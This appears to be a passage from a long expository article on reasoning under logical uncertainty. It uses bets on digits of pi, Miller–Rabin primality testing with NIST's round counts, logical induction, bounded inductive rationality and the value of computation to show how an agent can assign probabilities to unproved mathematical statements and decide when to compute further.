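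In these sums, every cookie is equally valuable. A robot that has only one cookie left might instead value cookies by their square root, so that five are worth about 2.24 times as much as one. Keeping the cookie then has a utility of 1, while buying the ticket has an expected utility of ¼ × 2.24 = 0.56. The robot should keep its cookie unless the probability of a 7 is above 1/2.24, about 0.45.

### An empirical and a logical unknown in one table

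The outcome may also depend on physical facts. The table then needs a column for each combination of the mathematical answer and the physical facts. If a ticket pays only when the prime ends in 7 and a fair die shows an even number, the robot wins with probability ¼ × ½ = ⅛. Manfred uses such combined bets to argue that the robot should assign probabilities to mathematical facts at all. With dice, the robot can make bets at any odds, which is one of the conditions of Cox's theorem. The theorem derives the rules of probability from requirements on degrees of plausibility.

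The robot can multiply the two probabilities here because the die has no connection with the prime, but other risks can depend on it. Suppose the seller of the five-cookie tickets has sold a great many on 7. If the prime ends in 7, there is a 40% chance that the seller will go bankrupt and pay nothing.

| | 7, seller pays | 7, seller bankrupt | Not 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
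| Buy | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buying now has an expected utility of 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the robot should decline. The seller has a 90% chance overall of staying solvent. A robot that multiplied this by 1/4 would put its chance of winning at 0.225 instead of 0.15, value the ticket at 0.125, and buy it. The simple formula still works with the correct probabilities, because one more ticket makes no real difference to whether the seller goes bankrupt.

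### Accepting a number as prime

Creating a key for RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, involves a decision like this. An RSA key is built from two large primes. To find each prime, a program draws random odd numbers of, say, 1,024 bits (about 308 decimal digits) until one passes a test for being prime. This is usually the Miller–Rabin test, which is fast but can be wrong.

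The test subtracts 1 from the number being tested and writes the result as an odd number times a power of 2. For 65, this gives 64 = 1 × 2⁶. In each round, the program picks a random base, raises it to that odd number, and then squares the result repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by the tested number at each step. If the tested number is prime, the sequence of remainders must either start at 1 or reach the tested number minus 1.

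With base 2, the sequence for 65 is 2, 4, 16, 61, 16, 61. It never reaches 64, so 65 is not prime. With base 8, the sequence is 8, 64, so 65 passes the round even though it equals 5 × 13. It passes with only four of the 62 permitted bases. A prime passes every round. A composite (a number that is not prime) has at most a 1/4 chance of passing any one round, so its chance of passing k rounds is at most 4⁻ᵏ.

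To decide whether to accept a number that has passed, the program needs the probability that it is composite, which also depends on how common primes are. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. For 1,024-bit numbers, this is about one in 710, or one in 355 among odd numbers. So for every prime it draws, the program draws about 354 composites, of which at most 354 × 4⁻ᵏ pass k rounds on average. Each composite has at most a one in 1,024 chance of passing five rounds, but that still allows up to 0.35 passing composites for each prime, so a number that passes could have up to a 26% chance of being composite.

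The 2023 *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* from NIST, the US standards institute, warns against confusing these two probabilities. Someone generating primes should normally care about the chance that a number that passed a primality test is composite. Someone checking a number from another party may care more about the chance that a composite would pass.

Let 1 unit of utility be the effort saved by not having to find another candidate. Rejecting the number has a utility of 0. Accepting it has a utility of 1 if it is prime and −1,000,000,000 if it is composite. By the threshold formula, the program should accept the number only if the probability that it is composite is below about one in a billion.

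With the rough bound of 354 × 4⁻ᵏ, this takes 20 rounds. But that bound assumes that every composite passes as easily as the worst ones, which are rare. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993) showed in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test* that for random odd numbers of at least 51 bits, the chance that an accepted number is composite is at most 4⁻ᵏ, even after allowing for the scarcity of primes. *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* (1996) extended this to all lengths from two bits up. With the 4⁻ᵏ bound, 15 rounds are enough.

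NIST reduces the number of rounds further by using the sharper calculations of Damgård and colleagues. For 1,024-bit primes, it requires only four rounds to keep the chance of error to at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and five rounds for 2⁻¹¹².

| Bound on the chance that an accepted number is composite | Rounds | Value of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case composites, with the density of primes | 20 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
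| Random draws, general bound | 15 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Random draws, NIST's figure for 1,024 bits | 4 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

After four rounds, accepting has an expected utility of almost exactly 1, compared with 0 for rejecting. The billion was a guess, but the decision hardly depends on it, because the program should reject only if a bad key would be at least about 10³⁰ times as harmful as another search. The billion may even be too high, since NIST notes that a composite in an RSA signing key affects only one user, who would soon notice because the signatures would almost certainly fail to verify.

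### Bets from a better-informed party

Ruth's friend had not worked out the digit of pi before offering her the bet. Suppose she now suspects that he may have. Her choice still has no effect on the digit, but the offer itself may tell her something about it. She should therefore use the probability of each answer given that he made the offer:

EU(s) = Σ P(φ given the offer) × U(o(s, φ)).

This is still the simple formula, because the same probability applies whether she accepts or declines. Only the information that probability is based on has changed.

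Let r be the probability that the friend knows the digit. Suppose that if he knows it, he offers the bet only when the digit is odd and Ruth would lose, and that if he doesn't know it, he offers the bet anyway. He is then certain to make the offer if the digit is odd, and makes it with probability 1 − r if the digit is even. By Bayes' rule,

P(even given the offer) = (1 − r) / (2 − r).

Ruth's threshold is 0.4, and this probability is above 0.4 only if r is less than 1/3. She should accept if she thinks there is a 10% chance that he knows the digit, but not if she thinks there is a 50% chance.

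The answer also depends on what else the friend might have done. Perhaps he always offers some bet. If he knows the digit, he picks the side on which Ruth will lose, and if he doesn't, he picks a side at random. An offer on "even" is then stronger evidence against "even", because a friend who doesn't know the digit would make it only half the time. The probability of "even" falls to (1 − r) / 2, and Ruth should accept only if r is below 1/5.

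If the friend lets Ruth choose which side to take at the same stakes, she can protect herself by tossing a coin to pick one. She then wins with probability 1/2 however much he knows, and the bet is worth the original $1 to her.

An agent that faces many offers can also learn from its results. Oesterheld and colleagues allow offers to carry information, such as a note giving the trillionth digit of pi, so their definition of an unpredictable series accounts for everything the agent can learn from the offers. If a seller offered bets only on digits that lose, the rule "bet on the digit and expect 0.49" would keep failing its tests, and the agent could safely reject that rule.

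The same problem arises with primes supplied by someone else. Einsele and Paterson (2023), in *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test*, note that average-case bounds suit numbers drawn at random, but worst-case bounds are necessary when an adversary may have chosen the number. This can happen in secure messaging, for example, if a server supplies the numbers the encryption relies on.

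In *Prime and Prejudice* (2018), Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues examined how well a wide range of cryptographic software handles such numbers. They constructed 2,048-bit composites that OpenSSL, a widely used library, declared prime with probability 1/16 in its default configuration, although the advertised chance of error was 2⁻⁸⁰. The two figures are consistent if the advertised one is for random numbers, since 1/16 is 4⁻², the worst-case chance of error for two rounds.

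Suppose a program thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that its supplier is malicious and has sent one of these composites, and that an honest supplier would always send a prime. If the number passes the test, the probability that it is composite is about (1/1,000) × (1/16), or 6 in 100,000. This is far above the threshold of one in a billion, so the program should reject the number. Ten rounds with fresh random bases would bring the probability below the threshold. Limiting any composite's chance of passing to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would take 50 rounds, whereas NIST requires four for a 1,024-bit number that the program has drawn itself.

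More rounds help only if the supplier can't predict the bases. Albrecht and colleagues also constructed 1,024-bit composites that always passed the test in another library, GNU GMP, at its recommended minimum number of rounds. When such numbers can pass, a pass gives the program no evidence about whether its supplier is malicious, so the probability that the number is composite stays at one in 1,000, a million times the threshold.

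## Obtaining probabilities for unproved statements

A program that tests whether a number is prime can rely on a theorem about how often composites pass the test. Most unproved statements have no such theorem, so the agent has to get their probabilities some other way.

Whatever their source, the probabilities must be consistent with each other. Otherwise, the expected utility of a strategy will depend on how the agent groups the possibilities into columns in its table. For example, Manfred's robot gave each of the four endings a probability of 1/4, so the five-cookie ticket on a prime ending in 7 was worth 0.25 cookies. If the robot combined 1, 3 and 9 into a single column and gave it a probability of 0.6, while still giving 7 a probability of 1/4, the same ticket would be worth ¼ × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 cookies.

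The probabilities should also match how often statements of the same kind are true. If Ruth gave "even" a probability of 0.9 and "odd" a probability of 0.1 for every remote digit of pi, her probabilities would be consistent with each other. But she would be willing to pay $9 for a ticket that returns $10 if the digit is even, and if half the digits are even, she would lose $4 per ticket on average. She also needs the probabilities before she has to decide, so a method that takes longer than computing the digit is no use.

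### Consistency with recognised implications

Standard probability theory requires an agent's probabilities to be consistent with every logical implication, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Hacking answered Savage by requiring this only for implications the agent has recognised. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber developed a version of this idea in which "A implies B" is a further statement with its own probability. The agent may be unsure whether A implies B, but if it supposes that A is true and that A implies B, it must treat B as certain. In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed that an agent assign probabilities only to the limited set of statements it is considering, and make them consistent with whatever it can deduce with limited effort.

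We can try this approach on the two tickets, each paying $1, that Ruth sold at a loss because she had not noticed that A implies B. She gave A and B a probability of 1/2 each, and sold the ticket against A for $0.50 and the ticket for "A and B" for $0.25, which guaranteed that she would lose $0.25.

Kurros, a particle physicist who gave this example in an online discussion of logical uncertainty, suggested treating "A implies B" as one more uncertain statement and a proof of it as one more piece of evidence. Suppose Ruth gives the implication a probability of 1/2, whether or not A is true. If A is true and the implication holds, B must be true. In every other case, she gives B a probability of 1/2. Her probability that A and B are both true is then

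½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 3/8,

so she charges $0.375 for the second ticket instead of $0.25. Someone who knows about the implication can still buy both tickets at a profit, but the profit falls from $0.25 to $0.125. When Ruth finds the proof, she gives "A and B" the same probability as A, charges $0.50 for each ticket, and loses nothing.

Her probability for B also has to change. Adding up the cases gives 5/8, because the chance that A implies B is a reason to expect B. Kurros noticed the same thing in a similar calculation, after first assuming that one could choose the probability of B freely.

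How much the remaining loss of $0.125 counts against Ruth is unclear because, as Kurros pointed out, a buyer with extra information about the physical world could profit in the same way. In 1990 the philosopher Ellery Eells made the related complaint that an agent would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every Dutch book, because a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't.

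One could measure such losses instead of forbidding them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, proposed using rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. A rate of incoherence compares a guaranteed loss with the amount at stake. At her original prices, Ruth could lose at most $0.50 on the ticket against A and $0.75 on the ticket for A and B. Her guaranteed loss of $0.25 is 20% of the $1.25 total. At her revised prices, her guaranteed loss is $0.125 out of $1.125, or about 11%.

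None of this determines which probabilities Ruth should start from. If she hasn't worked out anything about a digit of pi, she can give a probability of 0.9 to its being even without violating any implication she has recognised.

### Scoring a method on many statements

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, argued that we cannot meaningfully assess a probability assigned to a single mathematical statement. The best probability for a true statement is 1, and a program could output 1 without any reasoning if its author happened to write the right answer into it. But we can assess a method that assigns probabilities to a whole class of statements within a fixed limit on computing time.

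MacFie does this with scoring rules. One of them, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. If half of the remote digits of pi are even, a method that always gives "even" a probability of x has an average score of

½(1 − x)² + ½x².

This is 0.41 for x = 0.9 and reaches its lowest value, 0.25, at x = ½. A method that computed every digit would score 0, but it would take too long. So if no faster method can predict the digits, Ruth should use ½.

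The same approach rewards an agent for using what it can easily find out. About one in 710 numbers of 1,024 bits is prime, so one method could give every such number that probability. A second method could check whether the number is odd, then give odd numbers a probability of one in 355 and even numbers a probability of 0. Both methods' probabilities match the true frequencies, but the second method has the better average score.

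The average depends on which statements the agent expects to face. If we judge a method by its worst case instead, the best policy is to assign every statement probability 1/2, unless the method can solve the whole class exactly. Many conjectures also don't belong to any obvious class, and MacFie lists the choice of class among the reasons two people may disagree about a probability.

Kurt Gödel gave an example in which the choice looks easy. He considered the statement that, for each n, there is at least one digit other than 0 between the nth and the n²-th digits of pi. He thought its probability approached 1 as one checked larger and larger n. The philosopher George Boolos wondered whether it made sense to ask at what n the probability passed 0.999.

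If Ruth treats the digits of pi as random, she can answer Boolos. For n = 3, the five digits between the 3rd and the 9th are all 0 with probability 1/100,000, and for larger n the chance is far smaller. So after checking n = 2, she should be more than 99.99% confident. But this assumes that the digits behave like random ones, and if she has even a 1% doubt about that, the doubt matters much more than the 1/100,000 chance. MacFie adds that a general statement like Gödel's may have neither a proof nor a refutation, in which case the outcome of a bet on it is undefined.

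### Logical induction

Eells objected that the bookmaker in a Dutch book argument can use any logical fact. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) respond by limiting what the bookmaker can compute. They describe a reasoner as a market that sets a price every day for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 1/2.

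A slow process proves theorems alongside the market. On day n, it might list every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The market has to set sensible prices for statements that this process has not reached yet.

The bookmakers are *traders*. A trader is a program that takes all the prices so far as input and outputs how many shares of each statement to buy or sell at today's prices. A trader's running time can increase each day, but no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

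Nobody knows yet which statements are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth under these assignments never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

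Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could have lost before then is $4.50, the price of nine shares. On day 10, its ten shares are worth $10 and have cost $5. Its profit then grows by 50 cents every day without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

A trader could treat Ruth's tickets the same way. If the market kept selling "not A" at 50 cents and "A and B" at 25 cents, the trader could buy the pair every day. Once the proof that A implies B appeared, each pair would be worth $1, and the trader's profits would grow without limit. So the sum of the two prices must approach $1. But a trader that buys the pair once gains only 25 cents, which the criterion allows. A reasoner can make any finite number of such mistakes and still satisfy the criterion, so it doesn't have to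 be logically omniscient.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can set prices that meet the criterion. Each day, their algorithm combines the orders of a growing list of traders, each with a budget that limits its losses. It then searches for prices at which the combined order can gain only a tiny amount, whichever statements turn out to be true.

Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly to them. One problematic statement is "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents it is true, so traders should buy, and at any other price it is false, so they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must then do neither at some price in between.

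In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) illustrate self-referential claims with a friend who has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think the claim "You will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow" is to be true. If you become confident that it is true, your probability rises above 80% and the claim becomes false, but if you become confident that it is false, your probability falls below 80% and the claim becomes true. A logical inductor given a series of such claims learns to give them probabilities very close to 80%.

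A logical inductor also learns patterns before it has proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes so long to run that the proof process can't keep up. The market learns to price the three possible outputs of each run at a total of about $1, long before the run finishes. If the prices kept adding up to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each output, wait for the result, and keep 10 cents.

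The market treats digits that look random in a similar way. For example, the positions in a series of digits of pi can grow so fast that nobody can compute each digit by the day its price matters. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each time and pay out $1 for about one digit in ten, gaining 5 cents per share on average. It could limit its risk by waiting for the results of earlier sales and keeping to a budget, while its profits grew without bound. If the price stayed at 5 cents, it could profit by buying instead. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents, and by the same reasoning the price of "this digit is even" must approach 50 cents.

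This argument depends on the digits being hard to predict. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of statements *pseudorandom* with frequency p if a fraction p of them are true and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can select an infinite subsequence in which the fraction is different. For such a sequence, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches p. Once someone computes a digit, the price of the statement about it goes to 0 or 1.

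Comparing these probabilities with how often the statements turn out to be true can be misleading if many statements depend on the same digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a series in which the first statement depends on whether a remote digit of pi is even, the next 10 all depend on another digit, the next 100 on another, and so on. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give every statement a probability of 1/2. But just after a group of a billion true statements, at least 90% of the statements it has rated at 1/2 will have been true. A logical inductor still learns to give these statements a probability of about 1/2.

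A logical inductor also avoids settling on certainty without proof. Suppose the axioms cannot refute some statement, but its price keeps falling towards zero. A trader with $1 can spend up to 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than $1 but collects an unlimited number of shares, each of which might be worth $1. The price must therefore stay above some positive level in the long run.

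Ruth could use a logical inductor's price as P(even) in her table. If her bet also depended on a die roll, she could multiply that price by the probability of the roll. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this approach has problems when an agent uses such prices to evaluate its own possible choices, but the digit does not depend on Ruth's choice.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Ruth needs P(even) only to work out what the bet is worth. Oesterheld and colleagues leave out the probability and have the agent learn directly what its options are worth. In each round, as in the repeated bets on pi, their agent chooses an option and gives an *estimate* of its reward. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1, but never learns what reward the other options would have given.

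The rules that the agent tests are called *hypotheses*. Each one recommends an option in every round and promises a reward, and the agent *tests* it by taking that option. Write rₜ for the reward in round t, eₜ for the agent's estimate and hₜ for the promise of a particular hypothesis. The agent's two conditions are then, in exact form:

- **No overestimation:** the average of eₜ − rₜ over all rounds so far must not stay above any positive number in the long run.
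- **Coverage:** if hₜ is greater than eₜ in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis, and the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the tests must fall without limit across those rounds.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and if an agent always estimates 1, no hypothesis can promise more than its estimate. To meet both, an agent has to find good options and value them correctly.

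Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses each round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts empty and receives a small allowance each round. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole account if the account holds less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

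Three hypotheses are enough to show how this works in the example where the agent repeatedly chooses between betting on a binary digit of pi and taking a sure payoff.

| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward | Effect of winning on the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payoff | The sure payoff | The sure payoff | None |
| Bet on the digit | 0.49 | 0.5 | Gains 0.01 on average |
| Bet on the digit | 0.9 | 0.5 | Loses 0.4 on average |

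At first, the hypothesis that promises 0.9 wins whenever it can afford a high enough bid, but it soon runs out of money and can then bid only what remains of its allowance. The other two can more and more often afford to bid what they promise. The agent then bets on the digit when the sure payoff is 0.3, because the hypothesis that promises 0.49 wins, and takes the sure payoff when it is 0.7. With only these three hypotheses, the agent would eventually switch at a sure payoff of 0.49. Others that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on bring the switching point closer to the correct threshold of 0.5.

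In one version, the hypothesis at position i in the list receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The total for each hypothesis grows without limit, but very slowly. In a million rounds, the third hypothesis receives about 1.6, enough to cover only about four average losses of 0.4. A hypothesis whose promises keep failing is therefore tested again and again for ever, but more and more rarely. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, that hypothesis must have lost nearly all of its growing allowance in tests, so the agent meets the coverage condition.

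The allowances also limit overestimation. When a winner pays more than it gets back, the difference must come out of the allowances, because no account can fall below zero. All the hypotheses together receive less than 24 in allowances over a million rounds, so the agent's estimates cannot exceed its rewards by more than 0.00003 per round on average.

The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it judges. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's next choice, recommend a different option, and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never test that prediction, so it could never justify rejecting the hypothesis.

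An agent that meets both conditions also avoids sustained losses to repeated Dutch books. If it can easily identify an option that guarantees at least a certain amount in each round, its average reward will eventually be at least that amount. So if it can always decline a seller's tickets at no cost, the seller can't keep taking its money at the same rate forever.

The agent's estimates are less flexible than a logical inductor's prices. The agent estimates the value of the choice it faces rather than the probability that "the digit is even", so it can't combine its estimates with the probability of a die roll to value a new kind of ticket. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether added conditions could make the agent's estimates consistent with one another in the way a logical inductor's prices are.

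### Odds for a single bet

Neither theory determines what odds Ruth should accept if her friend offers her a single bet this afternoon. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on any finite number of days. We could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and the market would still meet the criterion, but its prices would be useless to Ruth if she had to bet that day.

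She can't solve this problem by waiting for a guaranteed date either. Suppose a program could tell us, for any provable statement and any margin, the day after which the statement's price would always be within that margin of $1. An unprovable statement's price settles below $1, so for some margin it would be outside the margin after the day the program gave. A provable statement would eventually appear in the list of theorems. By watching for whichever happened first, a program could determine whether any given statement was provable, which is known to be impossible.

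The auction can also be extremely slow. Suppose the sure payoff is 0.4 in every round, and the only hypothesis that recommends betting on the digit is hundredth in the list. That hypothesis can't win until it has more than 0.4 in its account. With the allowances above, this takes more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰ rounds, and until then the agent keeps taking 0.4 when it could be earning 0.5 on average. A different list or set of allowances could make the agent learn much faster, but the two conditions don't determine which to choose.

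Ruth can still reason that she knows nothing that favours either parity, and that any method that predicts well over many such digits will eventually assign each parity a probability near 1/2. This reasoning is less helpful for a conjecture that isn't part of a long series of similar ones.

For example, many results in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm would need at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n)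 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every such c.

Someone who gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.95 may have been reasonable, since one in 20 statements with that probability should turn out false. To judge that probability, we would need to know how often comparable conjectures turn out false, and people could disagree about which conjectures are comparable.

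Whether this matters depends on the decision. Ruth's threshold is 0.4, so she doesn't need to know whether 1/2 is exactly right. But suppose an engineer had considered a design that relied on the hypothesis, and a failure would have cost 1,000 times as much as the design saved. By the threshold formula, the engineer should have used the design only if the hypothesis had a probability above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. The engineer would have needed to distinguish 0.99 from 0.9995, and neither logical induction nor bounded inductive rationality provides a way to do that for a single conjecture.

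## Deciding whether to act now or compute further

An agent that isn't sure enough of a mathematical fact can often work on the question longer before it acts. The extra work may lead to a better choice, but it takes time and perhaps money. The *value of computation* is the expected gain from the extra work, minus the loss from the time and any money it uses.

### Computing as one more strategy

The strategy "compute, then act on the answer" can have its own row in the outcome table, as "listen, then say the digit" did in the cookie game. Suppose Ruth gives a mathematical statement a probability of 0.6 and can take a bet that gains her 10 if the statement is true and loses her 10 if it is false. She could also first run a computation that settles the question but lowers her total by c, and then bet only if the statement is true.

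| | True | False | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Bet now | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute, then bet if true | 10 − c | −c | 6 − c |

Betting now is worth 2 and computing first is worth 6 − c, so she should compute first if c is less than 4. Computing helps only in the "false" column, where it saves her from losing 10. If the statement is true, she would win the bet anyway.

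An answer is worth most to an agent whose probability equals its threshold. Ruth's threshold here is 0.5, and at that probability a full answer would be worth 5 to her. At a probability of 0.99 it would be worth only 0.1, because she would almost certainly bet with or without the answer.

The same calculation deals with Savage's complaint about remote digits of pi. Ruth's original $4 bet on a digit was worth $1 to her, and would be worth ½ × 6 = $3 if she could find out the digit first. She should therefore pay up to $2 to learn the digit, but not $50. This answer depends on letting her assign the digit a probability of 1/2. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent that can turn left, turn right, or sit down and calculate which turn has the higher expected utility. If the agent is logically omniscient, it already knows which turn is better, so sitting down to calculate takes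 extra effort and leads to the same result.

Many computations provide evidence but don't settle the question. Suppose a quick check reports "true" or "false", and is right 80% of the time whether the statement is true or false. After a report of "false", the probability that the statement is true falls to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27, so Ruth declines the bet. If she bets only after a report of "true", her expected utility is 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 4, so the check is worth 2. A check that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because a report of "false" would lower her probability only to 0.55, and she would still bet.

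Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, measure the value of such information as the agent's expected utility when it chooses after learning the result minus its expected utility when it chooses before. Leaving aside the time and effort of computing, this difference is never negative for an agent on its own, because the agent can always ignore the result and choose as it would have without it. The argument holds only if the same strategies still lead to the same outcomes once the agent has the answer, and the agent updates its probabilities correctly. It can fail when other people respond to what the agent knows, for example if Ruth's friend offers bets only to people who haven't worked out the answer.

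### A theorem prover that may have to stop early

Horvitz and Klein calculated the value of computation for a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. The program adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and rewrites everything as a list of *clauses*. Each clause gives several alternatives, at least one of which must be true, such as "A, or not B, or C". The program tries to pick one alternative from every clause without picking both a symbol and its negation. If it succeeds, it has found a counterexample, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such selection exists, the conclusion follows.

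With 20 clauses of three alternatives each, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible selections. If the program's first three picks contradict each other, for example, it can discard all 129 million selections that begin with them. It can add up the selections it has ruled out to calculate what share of the search it has completed.

Horvitz and Klein ran the program on 750 random problems of this size, built from four symbols. In 30% of them there was no counterexample, so they used 0.3 as the prior probability that a claim was true. For the false claims, they recorded how far the search went before it found a counterexample. When the search was 40% complete, it had not yet found one for 20% of the false claims. (This is about what one would expect if each false claim had three counterexamples scattered at random, since 0.6³ is about 0.22.) The search is certain to get that far if the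 claim is true, so the probability of 0.68 mentioned earlier comes from Bayes' rule:

P(true given no counterexample so far) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.68.

Horvitz and Klein then added a sorting heuristic that reordered the alternatives within each clause before the search began. This exposed false claims sooner, leaving only 8% of them undetected after the first 40% of the search. The same rule gives the earlier figure of 0.84, from 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.08 × 0.7).

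The prior of 0.3 applies only to problems generated in this way, so an agent facing other problems would need new data. The problems were also so small, with only four symbols, that a 16-row truth table could settle any of the claims. The study shows how to do the calculation, but not that it saves time on hard problems. Horvitz and Klein expected more difficulty with first-order logic, which can express claims about all numbers. There the search space can grow during the search, so it may be impossible to tell what share is complete.

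### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

Suppose the program is considering whether to examine x more selections. Let hⱼ be the probability that it finds a counterexample at the jth one, and Fⱼ the utility of the best action once it knows that the claim is false. Let Uₓ be the expected utility of the best action if all x selections turn up nothing, and U₀ the expected utility of acting now. Fⱼ and Uₓ include any losses from the delay. Horvitz and Klein's net value of computation is then

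Σ hⱼ × Fⱼ + (1 − Σ hⱼ) × Uₓ − U₀,

where the sums run from the first selection to the xth.

We can apply this to a bet that gains 10 if one of their random claims is true and loses 10 if it is false. At a probability of 0.3, the agent should decline, so U₀ is 0. It would also decline after finding a counterexample, so every Fⱼ is 0, ignoring the resources the search uses. The probability that the first 40% of the search finds no counterexample is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44. In that case, the claim has a probability of 0.68 and the bet is worth about 3.64, so this much searching is worth 0.44 × 3.64 ≈ 1.6.

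| Amount of search | Probability of the claim if nothing turns up | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|
| One selection | Barely above 0.3 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| 40%, with sorting | 0.84 | 2.44 |
| All of it | 1 | 3 |

The best amount of search depends on the price. Suppose the agent must pay in advance, either 1 for 40% of the search or 2.5 for all of it. The partial search then has a net value of 0.6, or 1.44 with sorting, and the full search 0.5. The agent should therefore buy the partial search and bet if it finds no counterexample.

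An agent that looks only one step ahead would never begin the search, even though a long series of steps would be worthwhile. One selection cannot raise the probability from 0.3 to above 0.5, so the agent would decline the bet whatever it found, and the step would use resources for no benefit. Horvitz and Klein extended their formula to longer searches for this reason. If the estimates are correct, looking one step ahead never makes an agent continue for too long, because the agent continues only when taking one more step and then acting is better than acting now.

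The shortcut can still work well in practice. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used it in an Othello program that valued each step of its search as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption does not hold in general, but the program still comfortably beat alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining far fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions.

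### The regress of deliberation

To use the formula, an agent needs to know how likely the search is to succeed and how much computation it will take. Finding this out also takes computation, as Halpern and Pass acknowledge. The agent then has to decide whether that computation is worthwhile, which starts the endless regress that Savage expected.

For example, suppose Ruth thinks the full computation for her first bet is equally likely to reduce her utility by 1 or 7. The average reduction is 4, so computing has an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2, the same as betting now. If she could learn the reduction first, she would compute when it was 1, for an expected utility of 5, and bet immediately when it was 7, for an expected utility of 2. The average is 3.5, so she should give up at most 1.5 in utility for an estimate of the reduction. But she may also be unsure how long the estimate will take.

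She can't gain from going on like this forever. Even getting the answer immediately, with no loss of utility, would raise her expected utility only from 2 to 6. If each level of deliberation lowers it by at least 0.5, eight levels would use up everything she could gain. She therefore has a reason to stop somewhere, but still needs a way to decide where. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) describes the problem as one of explaining what would make it rational to stop, as people do in daily life. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) also treats the regress as a problem that needs solving.

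The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort spent deliberating, which he called "type II" rationality. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, interpret this as choosing the best combination of computation and action for each decision. They object that finding this combination may take more work than the original decision. Good suggested a fairly simple but far from optimal way to control the search in a chess program. Russell and Subramanian could not see how a type II rational agent would justify using such a method if it considered only the current decision.

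Another response is that an agent can maximise expected utility without calculating it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the principle specifies only which act to choose, not how to arrive at it. Habits, plans and rules of thumb often lead to the best act with little effort, and a musician who stopped to calculate the value of each possible next note would ruin the performance. Ruth could likewise follow a rule of never spending more than a minute on a $4 bet. This ends the regress in practice, but she still needs a good rule.

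### Lipman's two models

The economist Barton Lipman studied the regress from the point of view of someone modelling the agent. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) gives the example of an agent who can take either $100 or a sum that depends on a 500-digit number. The sum is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The modeller starts with these two options, then adds ways of finding out the sum, such as using a computer. The agent may not know how well these would work, so the modeller also adds ways of choosing between them, such as buying a book of algorithms.

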